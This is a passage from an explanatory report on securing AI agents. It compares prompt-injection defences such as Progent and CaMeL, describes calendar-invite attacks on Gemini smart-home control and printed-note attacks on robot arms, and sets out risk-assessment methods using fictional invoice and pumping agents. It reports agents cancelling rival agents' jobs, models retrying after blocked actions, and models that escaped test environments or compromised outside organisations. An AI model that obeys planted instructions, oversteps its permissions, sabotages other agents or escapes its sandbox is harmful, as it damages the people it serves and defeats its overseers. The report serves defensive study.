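| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
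| *Kairos* | Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |

Comparing results across the three sources is unreliable because their set-ups differ. The *SecureClaw* tests used adapted versions of the released software, and the *Kairos* tests used GPT-4.1 to write Progent's rules. The newer systems' developers also had a reason to want their own designs to do well. In each comparison, though, CaMeL let fewer attacks through than Progent, the other older system, but completed far fewer tasks.

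The rates also depend on how attacks are scored. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, and corrected the results for a third, where AgentDojo counted a call as successful even when Progent had blocked it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tests policies based on where data came from, more openly reports two rates, one using the benchmark's scoring and one treating an attack as failed if the policy refused all the attack's identifiable calls.

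Progent's 1.0% rate comes from a setting in which Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% with the initial rules and no later changes, and zero when a careful person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval, which suggests that reviewing would take little time.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. A person would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

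There is less evidence about attackers who adapt. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to make the model loosen Progent's rules, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one study of adaptive attacks on a policy-based monitor. Progent withstood the attacks in that study, but they all used a single template on AgentDojo. Other kinds of defence have looked just as strong until someone attacked them persistently.

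Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 tasks under attack with each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

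In each agent, every attack that got past CaMeL used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the model may still be vulnerable to stronger, adaptive attacks. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results measure only its separation of planning from reading. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped design the original CaMeL.

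*INFUSE* (2026) is the clearest evidence against both designs. It adapted them for agents that work through a command line and tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of ten comparisons, it found no clear difference in attack success between defended and undefended agents. A likely reason is that a command line is one tool that accepts almost any text, so a rule about arguments has little structure to check. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations, but its results give companies good reason to test a defence on their own tools before relying on it.

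### What still gets through

An agent can make a wrong choice that every rule allows. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription to a document-signing service and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The rules permit the supplier and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule could require approval for new commitments, but only if somebody anticipated the case.

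False facts can do harm even when the agent obeys no planted instruction. Suppose the forged invoice in the fictional company bills it for goods that nobody ordered but leaves the supplier's bank account unchanged. The agent would pay 4,300 euros to the genuine supplier, and the company would have to get its money back. The criminal would gain nothing, but a criminal who was a registered supplier could use the same trick to receive the money.

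*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that these attacks succeeded in 23.1% of tests against CaMeL's normal data policies with GPT-5.2, and in none when CaMeL also tracked indirect influence. An invoice has indirect influence if, for example, a program pays it today when it is marked "urgent" and next week otherwise. The word never enters the payment request, but it determines when the payment happens. Stricter tracking can catch this, but no tracking can establish whether the goods arrived. To check that, the agent program has to compare the invoice with a purchase order or delivery record.

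Policies can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. If the fictional company forbids edits to the field "bank account" but its software also stores the number in a field called "payment details", Progent will enforce the rule as written, which won't stop the agent from changing the number in the second field.

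Finally, a monitor can't stop an effect that it doesn't observe. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets:

**effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy allows**

Checking an agent's action against the rules requires an accurate account of what each tool does. A tool might start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, and the old rules would still allow it. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. The company running the agent would compare each new version of a tool with its contract. This is difficult for an outside service whose code the company can't inspect, and a contract that leaves out an effect gives false assurance.

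The monitor Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but then it doesn't cover tools built into the agent program. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to its user. If a forged invoice led the fictional agent to tell Anna that supplier 212 had confirmed its new account, there would be no tool call for Progent to block. Even refusals can leak information, and *guardscope* cites an attack that extracts it from which requests a monitor denies.

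### The objection that strict rules make agents useless

Strict rules make an agent somewhat less useful. For rules about tool calls, the loss can be small with some tools and severe with others. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points. When the agent was under attack, Progent raised the share from 54.0% to 61.3%, because the undefended agent often followed the attacker instead of finishing its work. *INFUSE* found a much larger loss on the command line, where Progent reduced completion by 64–75% in relative terms for three of the four models with reported figures.

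CaMeL interferes more with the agent's work. Its planning model has to write the whole program before seeing any data, so it can't adjust when a file has an unexpected layout. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable results. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 points across all five and 0.85 for those two. If the trend continues, these reductions will shrink as models improve, but five models are too few to be sure.

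CaMeL's planning model, like Conseca's policy model, can't handle a request to do whatever an email asks. Progent can handle it by asking for approval when the agent needs more permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe research into a middle way, such as Prudentia, which considers the data rules while planning and so avoids some unnecessary requests for approval.

The objection is therefore strong against data tracking in a general assistant, which gets a different task every hour, but much weaker for the fictional invoice agent. Paying invoices follows the same few steps each week, so a developer could write and test the program once instead of having a model write it every time.

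Even an increase in failures as large as the benchmark's might be acceptable. If the agent failed on an extra 13.4% of the company's 60 weekly invoices, a clerk would have to process about eight more by hand. At ten minutes each, that is 80 minutes of work a week, which the company can weigh against losing 4,300 euros or more each time a forged invoice succeeds.

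## What changes when an agent can control physical equipment?

The limits on the fictional invoice agent rely on refusal being safe, which it usually is because an unpaid invoice can wait a few days. Refusal is often unsafe when an agent controls physical equipment, since doing nothing can also cause damage.

In a second fictional example, a water company uses an AI agent at a pumping station that supplies a hillside town. An industrial controller, a small computer running fixed code, adjusts the pump's speed many times a second to keep the water at a target pressure, normally 5 bar. The agent reads the sensors and can change the target, start pumps or switch between them.

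| Difference | Fictional invoice agent | Fictional pumping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a mistake | The company may recover a wrong payment | Restoring the old pressure doesn't repair a burst pipe |
| Timing | An hour's delay rarely matters | A few seconds can matter |
| Checking the facts | A clerk can phone the supplier | The agent knows the pressure only through sensors |
| Losing access midway | The payment is either scheduled or not | The equipment may stop between two safe conditions |

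The station's power supply can run only one pump at a time, so to switch pumps the agent must stop pump 1 and then start pump 2. If the security team revokes the agent's credential between the two commands, or its token expires, neither pump runs and the town loses water. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a single command, "change to pump 2". The controller then carries out both steps and returns to pump 1 if pump 2 doesn't start. Revoking the credential then blocks the agent's next command without interrupting the current one.

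### Permission to read, recommend, change and override

"Control of the pump" is too broad for a single permission. The fictional company divides it into four:

| Permission | Example | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor | See the pressure and the tank level | Yes |
| Recommend a setting | Suggest 4.6 bar to the operator | Yes |
| Change a setting within a range | Set a target from 4 to 6 bar, moving by at most 0.2 bar a minute | Yes, while the sensors agree |
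| Override a safety limit | Run a pump when its supply tank is nearly empty | No, only an engineer at the station can do this |

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, defines similar levels of authority. At the lowest level, a model may explain and recommend. At the next, it may propose corrective actions for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed operating range. Its authority can shrink during an incident, for example when sensor data become unreliable, but the model's claim to need more authority is not grounds for expanding it.

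Misra and colleagues also judge a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. A model might correctly identify a cooling failure, then recommend a response that relies on a faulty flow meter or comes too late. In their framework, an action must pass every check on evidence, authority, procedure and physical consequences, so a good explanation can't make up for a failed check. They wrote the framework's two plant profiles themselves and present no model results.

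### An independent interlock

An interlock stops equipment from operating in a dangerous condition. At the fictional station, running a pump without water will destroy it, so a float switch in the supply tank cuts power to the pump motors when the water falls below 1 metre.

1. At 14:00, the agent sees demand rising and sends a command to change to pump 2.
2. A gateway confirms that the agent's token is valid and that it may switch pumps.
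3. The controller accepts the command. Its last tank reading was 1.4 metres, but that reading is 20 minutes old.
4. The water has since fallen to 0.8 metres, so the float switch has cut the power and pump 2 doesn't start.
5. The controller reports the failure, and the agent program alerts the operator.

The gateway correctly treated the agent as authorised to switch pumps. The interlock separately checks whether a pump can run safely now, and would block an engineer's command in the same way.

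The interlock works here because it has its own sensor and wiring, and no settings that the agent can reach. An interlock that used the controller's old reading would have let the pump start. Once tripped, the interlock should also keep the pump off until a person resets it. Otherwise, an agent that kept retrying, as the model did after blocked actions in the CapScope tests, might start the pump whenever a ripple lifted the float.

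Interlocks protect only against dangers that engineers anticipated. This interlock would not stop the agent from choosing a permitted target that left the highest houses with a trickle of water.

### Why a command's wording doesn't show whether it is safe

A language model could check commands before they reach the controller, but it would need to know the condition of the equipment. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who asks for a machine speed of 100 revolutions per minute. The command is safe if the light curtain, a protective beam around the machine, is clear, but unsafe if something is blocking it.

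A model that sees only the command can't tell these cases apart. If it always gives the same answer, it will be right in one case and wrong in the other. Guessing doesn't help either. If the model allows the command with probability q, its expected number of correct answers across the two cases is:

**q + (1 − q) = 1**

Taukoor and colleagues tested four small open models on 15 such pairs, counting a pair only if the model got both cases right.

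| Model | Command only | With safety rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without machine state came from random variation between runs. Llama 3.1 8B denied 94% of commands even with complete information. Its simple accuracy score would still look respectable, because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe and a model that denied every command would score 66%.

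Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules themselves and sent no commands to equipment. The state values were complete and current, unlike the 20-minute-old tank reading. Larger models may use state information better, but the argument about missing information applies to models of any size. The team therefore recommends keeping independent interlocks and checking each proposed change against the rules and trusted, current machine state.

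### An incomplete instruction

Suppose an operator at the fictional station types "lower the pressure". The instruction doesn't specify how far, how fast or for how long. A target of 4.5 bar might reduce leaks overnight, while 3 bar would leave the highest houses without water. The agent's permission rules out 3 bar and sudden changes, but allows any target of 4 bar or higher.

The agent should ask, but the equipment keeps running while the agent waits for an answer. The company therefore needs to define a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can remain without causing harm while people work out what is wrong or what they want.

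| Measured pressure | What the station does while the agent waits |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 bar | Keeps the present target |
| Above 6 but below 8 bar | Runs the pump at a fixed, lower speed that engineers have tested |
| 8 bar or more | A second interlock stops the pump |

In the first case, the agent asks what pressure the operator wants and until when. In the second, something other than the agent's target has probably raised the pressure, since the agent can't set a target above 6 bar. The station lowers the pressure first, then the agent asks whether the operator wants it lower still.

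Switching equipment off is not always safe. At 5 bar, stopping the pump would cut off the town's supply for no reason. A heating controller can usually turn off a boiler safely in summer, but in a hard frost the pipes might freeze.

### A false sensor reading

Suppose the main pressure sensor sticks at 3 bar while the real pressure is 5. The controller compares 3 with its target of 5 and speeds up the pump. The reading doesn't change, so the controller speeds up the pump again, and the real pressure rises towards 9 bar.

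The agent's target stays at 5 bar throughout, so every permission check passes. The permitted range limits the target pressure the agent may request, but not the actual pressure in the pipe.

The company's first protection is a second sensor. If the two readings differ by more than 0.5 bar for ten seconds, the station enters its safe state for this fault:

- The controller ignores both pressure readings and runs the pump at the tested fixed speed.
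- The agent can still read sensors and make recommendations, but it can't change the target.
- A technician reads a mechanical gauge and decides which sensor is wrong before anyone restores the agent's permission.

The two sensors might fail together, for example if the pipe they share is blocked, so the 8-bar interlock has its own pressure switch at a different point.

Misra and colleagues count verifying, holding and escalating as valid actions when evidence is poor. A test that rewarded only corrective actions would penalise an agent for waiting for a technician to check a gauge.

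### Access management as a safety system

South argues that when an agent manages a city's water network or a fleet of delivery drones, authorization becomes part of the case that the system is safe. In South's illustrative example, which has not been tested, a machine-readable policy would define the agent's authority by setting a safe operating range, such as minimum and maximum reservoir levels and a pressure it must never exceed. Records would tie each action to the agent's identity, and any high-consequence decision outside the range would go to a human operator.

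The argument is a good reason to write physical limits into an agent's permissions, but a less convincing reason to make access management the main safety layer. An access system can check the requested target and the readings it receives, but both can look acceptable while the real pressure is dangerous, as with the stuck sensor. The station must also keep running when the authorization server is down. The fictional company therefore puts the range of 4 to 6 bar in the agent's permissions and relies on the interlock to enforce the 8-bar limit.

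### The smart-home attacks

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that prompt injection could affect devices in a real home. They tested Google's Gemini assistants using only their own accounts and kept the physical effects to their own premises.

The attack on the devices began with a calendar invitation containing planted instructions. When the user later asked the assistant about their calendar, the planted text entered the model's context, and the assistant used its connection to Google Home to operate devices the user had never mentioned. The researchers opened windows, turned on a boiler and switched lights on and off. These were 3 of 14 attack scenarios, which also included deleting calendar events and starting a video stream of the user. To target someone, an attacker mainly needed their email address.

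Nassi and colleagues rated opening the windows as a critical risk, because a burglar could enter or somebody could photograph the resident. They rated control of the boiler and lights as a high risk. They adapted the scoring method from car cybersecurity, so the ratings reflect judgements about harm and difficulty rather than how often the attacks succeed.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop protections. That June, Google said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It said internal testing had validated these measures. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of all 14 scenarios.

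Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They based this estimate on how much harder the attacks would become, so it doesn't establish how well Google's own changes work. They also suggest a button for reversing an action. This would work well for lights, and it could close a window, but it couldn't undo a burglary that happened while the window was open.

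### Newer tests on robots

An attacker can also plant text in view of a robot's camera. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues photographed a robot arm's workspace with printed notes beside the objects the arm was supposed to sort. They gave the photographs to three models and asked each to plan the arm's movements. The table shows how often the plans matched what the attacker wanted.

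| Operator's command | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the destination | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Names the object and destination | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| States the full sorting rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |
| All commands | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

More detailed commands didn't reliably protect the robot, and all three models did worst when the operator stated the full rule. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written explanation included an acknowledgement of the note, so a monitor that checks these explanations before the arm moves might catch many of the attacks.

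Covering all text in the image stopped every attack, but it could prevent a robot from reading labels it needs, such as a warning on a bottle. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene stopped 75–100% of attacks, depending on the model. No arm moved in these tests, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a real ground vehicle with a camera and reports that over 80% of attacks succeeded.

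### Guidance for industrial sites

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as those at the pumping station. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in OT. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is firmest on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

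The guidance places language models mainly in business networks, possibly working on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. It also advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved. A company following this advice would probably have the fictional agent read data and make recommendations for a long time before letting it change the pressure target.

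| Recommendation | At the fictional station |
|---|---|
| Send data out of the plant instead of giving AI lasting access to its network | The station sends readings to the agent, and an operator enters any change |
| Set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control | The controller holds 5 bar without the agent |
| Train staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses | A technician reads the gauge and listens to the pump |
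| Give the AI its own identity in the logs | The log separates the agent's actions from those of the controller and the operator |
| Test away from live equipment first | The agent practises on a simulated station |

Human approval can come too late when an agent controls physical equipment. CISA warns that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may be too slow for some processes. Decisions needed within a second should therefore be left to the fixed controller and the interlocks, because neither a person nor a language model can reliably make them in time.

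BP and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance, but its worked example, a system that predicts generator failures, is fictional. The guidance gives no measurements from operating plants, and the experiments above took place in private homes, test settings or software. Industrial sites have suffered serious cyberattacks, but the best-known ones didn't involve AI agents. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests agents on real industrial controllers, cites Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as attacks with physical effects. It also notes that a controller's own logic may overwrite even a valid command.

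Adding modern access controls to an old plant is also difficult. In April 2026, US agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Zero trust means verifying each request instead of trusting everything inside a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that the guide warns against applying office methods directly, because plants have old equipment, limited visibility and strict requirements to keep running. If the fictional station's controller were too old to check tokens, a gateway would have to check them. The company would then need to make sure operators could still control the pump if the gateway failed.

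## How can a security team assess permissions and behaviour together?

To decide where an agent needs a hard limit, a security team has to find out which harmful effects the agent can produce and how likely it is to produce them. The team can do this in a repeating cycle:

1. Map the agent's reach, including access it gains through tools, other agents and stored credentials.
2. Pick out the most harmful effects on the map.
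3. Test the agent with complete, incomplete, mistaken and manipulated instructions, and count how often it tries to produce those effects.
4. For each effect, combine how often the situation arises, how likely the wrong action is and how much the company could lose.
5. Reduce the largest risks by cutting access, changing the design or improving the agent's behaviour.
6. Test again, both after these changes and whenever the model, instructions or tools change later.

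### Why neither half is enough

Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover both the behaviour testers observe and the unauthorised effects that remain possible. A normal run can leave excess access unused. If the fictional invoice agent pays 300 genuine invoices correctly, the team doesn't know whether its account can also open the payroll.

A permission review has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show which permitted actions an agent is likely to take. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested this with pairs of agents on a simulated system for releasing software. Each agent had to complete its own release, but its account also let it cancel the other agent's jobs. Kanchi kept the permissions and task the same and varied three things: whether the reward depended on doing better than the other agent, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with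 the other agent's jobs, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain. The table shows how many of 52 runs included interference.

| Reward depends on | Interference in the list of actions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with the gain | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
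| Beating the other agent | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed with the gain | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The tool for interfering was available throughout, even when the list didn't mention it, so a permission review would give the same result for every row. Yet Sonnet 4.5 interfered in none of the runs under some conditions and in all of them under another.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in a total of 100 runs across this system and a simulated security operations centre. Their accounts could still cancel the other agent's jobs, so a team that tested only these models might wrongly conclude that the access was harmless. The models' written reasons for refusing mostly concerned harm and fairness, not whose job it was, so they might act differently if the same step looked harmless.

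### Mapping the agent's reach

The team can start with the agent's tools. *TraceGrant* (2026) divides tools into query tools, which read information, and effect tools, which send information or change something outside the agent. The effect tools show what damage the agent could do directly, while the query tools show what it could disclose and where an attacker's text could enter.

The name of a tool or token may reveal little about how much access it gives. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools in every project the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes.

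Next, the team looks for credentials the agent could use even though nobody intended it to. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends working out reachable access from active tokens, delegated credentials, cached sessions and the current access rules. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have counted as reachable access.

An agent may also inherit access from the person who created it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports practitioners' concerns that agents usually run with their creators' access. One healthcare specialist described how someone without clearance to see patient data could still see it through an agent that a cleared colleague had created. The map therefore needs to include the people who can use each agent, as well as the agent's own permissions.

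An agent's reach also extends through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes linking one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. Agents that can message each other are linked in both directions, because even a reply to a request can carry planted text. The company follows the links that exceed a chosen threshold of impact and adds the actions of every agent it reaches. This deliberately overstates reach, since sending an agent text doesn't guarantee control over it. The method also counts the power to approve someone else's access, which a list of the agent's own permissions to read and write data could miss. So far, it is supported only by a worked example.

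For the fictional invoice agent, the map might include these findings:

| Route | What the team finds | Effect it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Own permissions | The agent can edit supplier records and schedule payments | Payment to a criminal's account |
| Tool | The accounting tool's token also covers payroll | Disclosure of salaries |
| Stored credential | The reporting program's key is in a file the agent can read | Export of the whole ledger |
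| Another agent | The purchasing agent reads the invoice agent's notes and can create suppliers | A false supplier in the records |
| Approval | Marking a purchase order as "matched" makes another system pay it | Payments above the agent's own limit |

A second map should show where text comes from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping the map of authority separate from the map of information, then checking both at each tool call. The fictional company's information map shows that text from strangers' emails can pass through the model into the purchasing agent's notes, and its authority map shows that this agent can create suppliers. Together, the maps show how an outsider could use an email to get a supplier created.

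### Reach changes during a task

What an agent can reach can also change during a task. Yu and colleagues count unnecessary permissions at every step. Suppose a task has three steps that each need a different permission. An agent that holds all three throughout has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when needed but keeps it afterwards, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission instead expires after its step, the total is 0.

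Across 12 constructed tasks, the average totals were 26, 13 and 0. Those results follow from how the researchers designed the permissions. A small trial with the model Qwen2 7B shows why the difference can matter. The model had to read, draft, send and archive a message in a simulated mail system. After it sent the message, a planted delivery receipt contained a request to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent kept permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired.

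The agent completed its required steps in every run. But the researchers told the system exactly which permission each step needed, which a real company often couldn't specify in advance. For the fictional invoice agent, the team could at least check that its payment token stops working when the weekly run ends.

### Testing the agent's behaviour

The team then tests the effects it has chosen. It needs separate trials for each kind of instruction, because an agent that resists forged invoices may still repeat a payment when Anna is mistaken.

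| Instructions | Fictional trial | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Pay invoice 881, for 4,300 euros, to the account on record | Make one payment and change nothing else |
| Incomplete | Pay "the March invoice" when there are two | Ask which one |
| Mistaken | Repeat a failed payment that actually went through | Check the history and report the mistake |
| Manipulated | Pay an invoice that claims the supplier has changed banks | Leave the record alone and tell Anna |

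The trials with complete instructions show whether the agent can do the job and whether it overreaches without any provocation.

The team should record the agent's attempts separately from their effects in each trial. Zhou and Zhang distinguish blocked requests, completed violations, and permitted plans that the controls wrongly rejected. Suppose the fictional agent tries to edit a bank account in 12 of 300 trials and the records system blocks all 12 attempts. The control worked, but the team has also learned that the agent needed it in 4% of trials.

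The team can measure what the agent would do without controls by letting permitted actions take effect on copies of the real systems. Kanchi did this because blocking the action would have tested the strength of the control instead of the agent's behaviour. The team can then repeat the trials with the controls on.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that future benchmarks include realistic tool permissions, partial failures, deceptive documents and multi-step attacks. A partial failure would occur if the fictional payment service accepted a payment of 4,300 euros but its reply never reached the agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after such a timeout instead of repeating the same request. If it split the amount into two payments of 2,150 euros, a check for duplicates might not recognise them.

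Before testing starts, the team must also check what the test environment can reach. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had wrongly treated everything they could access as part of the exercise. The same month, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

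### What repeated trials can prove

A small failure rate can produce a failure surprisingly soon. If the agent fails with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of no failures in n attempts. With p = 1% and n = 100, it is about 37%, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

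The same reasoning shows how much a clean test can prove. The team looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the agent doesn't fail in 300 independent trials, the team can put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on its failure rate.

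| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule is too rough for very small tests. For 10 trials it gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%, the figure Kanchi also gives for a clean result in 10 runs.

Suppose the fictional company tests its agent on 300 forged invoices and the agent handles every one correctly. If 100 forged invoices arrive in the following year, that result is still compatible with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The true chance may be far lower, but the test can't establish that.

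### When the trials are not independent

The fictional company would need to test the agent on varied invoices, because running one invoice 300 times doesn't provide 300 independent trials. The invoices would need to differ in layout, language, supplier and wording, in roughly the proportions the company expects to receive. Kanchi similarly varied the starting situations, because it set most of the models to produce nearly the same output each time they started from the same one. Even so, Kanchi doesn't treat the runs as independent random draws from a single condition.

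Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they learn from each attempt. Suppose one forged wording in 100 always fools the fictional agent and the other 99 never do. Testing randomly chosen wordings would give a failure rate of about 1%. But an attacker who discovers the successful wording can use it on every later invoice, raising the failure rate for those invoices to 100%.

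Correlation can also make the formula overestimate the risk. If a criminal chose one of the 100 wordings at random and sent it 100 times, the chance of any success would be 1%, not the 63% the formula gives. But a company can't count on criminals repeating the same wording, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed.

The 1% limit is therefore a poor guide to deliberate attacks. For those attacks, the team should ask skilled testers who know the defences to try to defeat them, and should work out what the company would lose if such an attack succeeded.

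### Combining the results

For each harmful effect, the team can estimate a yearly risk:

**yearly risk = exposures per year × probability of a wrong action × greatest reachable loss**

An exposure is an occasion when the agent could take the wrong action, such as when a forged invoice arrives. The formula overstates the average loss when most failures cost less than the maximum, but it makes different risks easier to compare.

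In this invented example, the company runs 300 trials for each of two mistakes and uses the upper 95% limit on each failure rate. The payment service caps total payments to any newly changed account at 10,000 euros until a clerk has checked the account.

| Mistake | Exposures per year | Failures in 300 trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Greatest loss each time | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
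| Paying a criminal's account | 100 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Choosing the wrong accounting label | 3,000 | 15 | 8% | 2 euros | 480 euros |

False payments deserve attention first because they could cause larger losses than wrong labels. A report on behaviour alone would draw attention to the labels instead, because the agent got 15 of them wrong and never paid the criminal.

The team can now compare ways to reduce that risk:

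| Change | Failure rate | Greatest loss each time | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 63% |
| Halve the failure rate | 0.5% | 10,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 39% |
| Cut the payment limit tenfold | 1% | 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros | 63% |
| Do both | 0.5% | 1,000 euros | 500 euros | 39% |

Cutting the limit leaves one-fifth as much yearly risk as halving the failure rate would. It doesn't make the agent less likely to be fooled, so the company should still expect incidents, but smaller ones.

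The lower limit is also easier to verify than the failure rate. The team would need about 600 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.5%, and would have to repeat them after a model update. To test the limit, the team can submit a payment of 1,001 euros and check that the payment service rejects it, then try two payments of 600 euros. If the service accepts both smaller payments, the limit doesn't cap the total loss.

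A low limit also creates extra work. If 25 suppliers a year really change banks and send invoices for more than 1,000 euros, somebody has to check those accounts before the agent can pay in full. That seems a small burden here, but the same limit on every invoice could send Anna dozens of requests a week.

Average cost is a poor guide when a single loss could ruin a company. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million euros has an average cost of 100 euros, which looks trivial beside the accounting labels. The fictional company should set a maximum loss it could survive and remove any access that could cause a larger one, however well the agent performs.

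### Changing access and testing again

Removing access can prevent a particular effect no matter how often an agent fails. The rule against editing bank details, for example, prevents forged account changes. Kanchi considers permissions tailored to each task unachievable at scale, because companies set permissions by role and rarely revise them, while assignments change by the hour. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that they are achievable, because an agent's task arrives as text from which software can work out the permissions. For now, Kanchi's view seems stronger for agents with varied work, though not for the fictional invoice agent.

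Where the agent must keep a dangerous permission, the company can limit how much of it the agent uses. *Bounded Agents* gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 for the damage it could do, and gives each agent a budget:

**remaining reach = resources within the agent's scope whose score is no greater than its unused budget**

Suppose the fictional agent has a budget of 1, and a supplier record scores 0.6. After one edit, only 0.4 remains, so the agent can't edit another such record until somebody renews its budget. If it delegates work, the next agent's reach can't exceed its own. How well this protects the system depends on how well somebody chooses the scores.

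The team must test again after any such change, because the agent may find another route to the same harm. In Kanchi's simulated security operations centre, each of two agents had to resolve its own incident by a deadline, and both needed the same limited help. Without a defence, the agent's rival missed its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. Both figures fell to zero when Kanchi added a program that blocked any action on the rival's incident.

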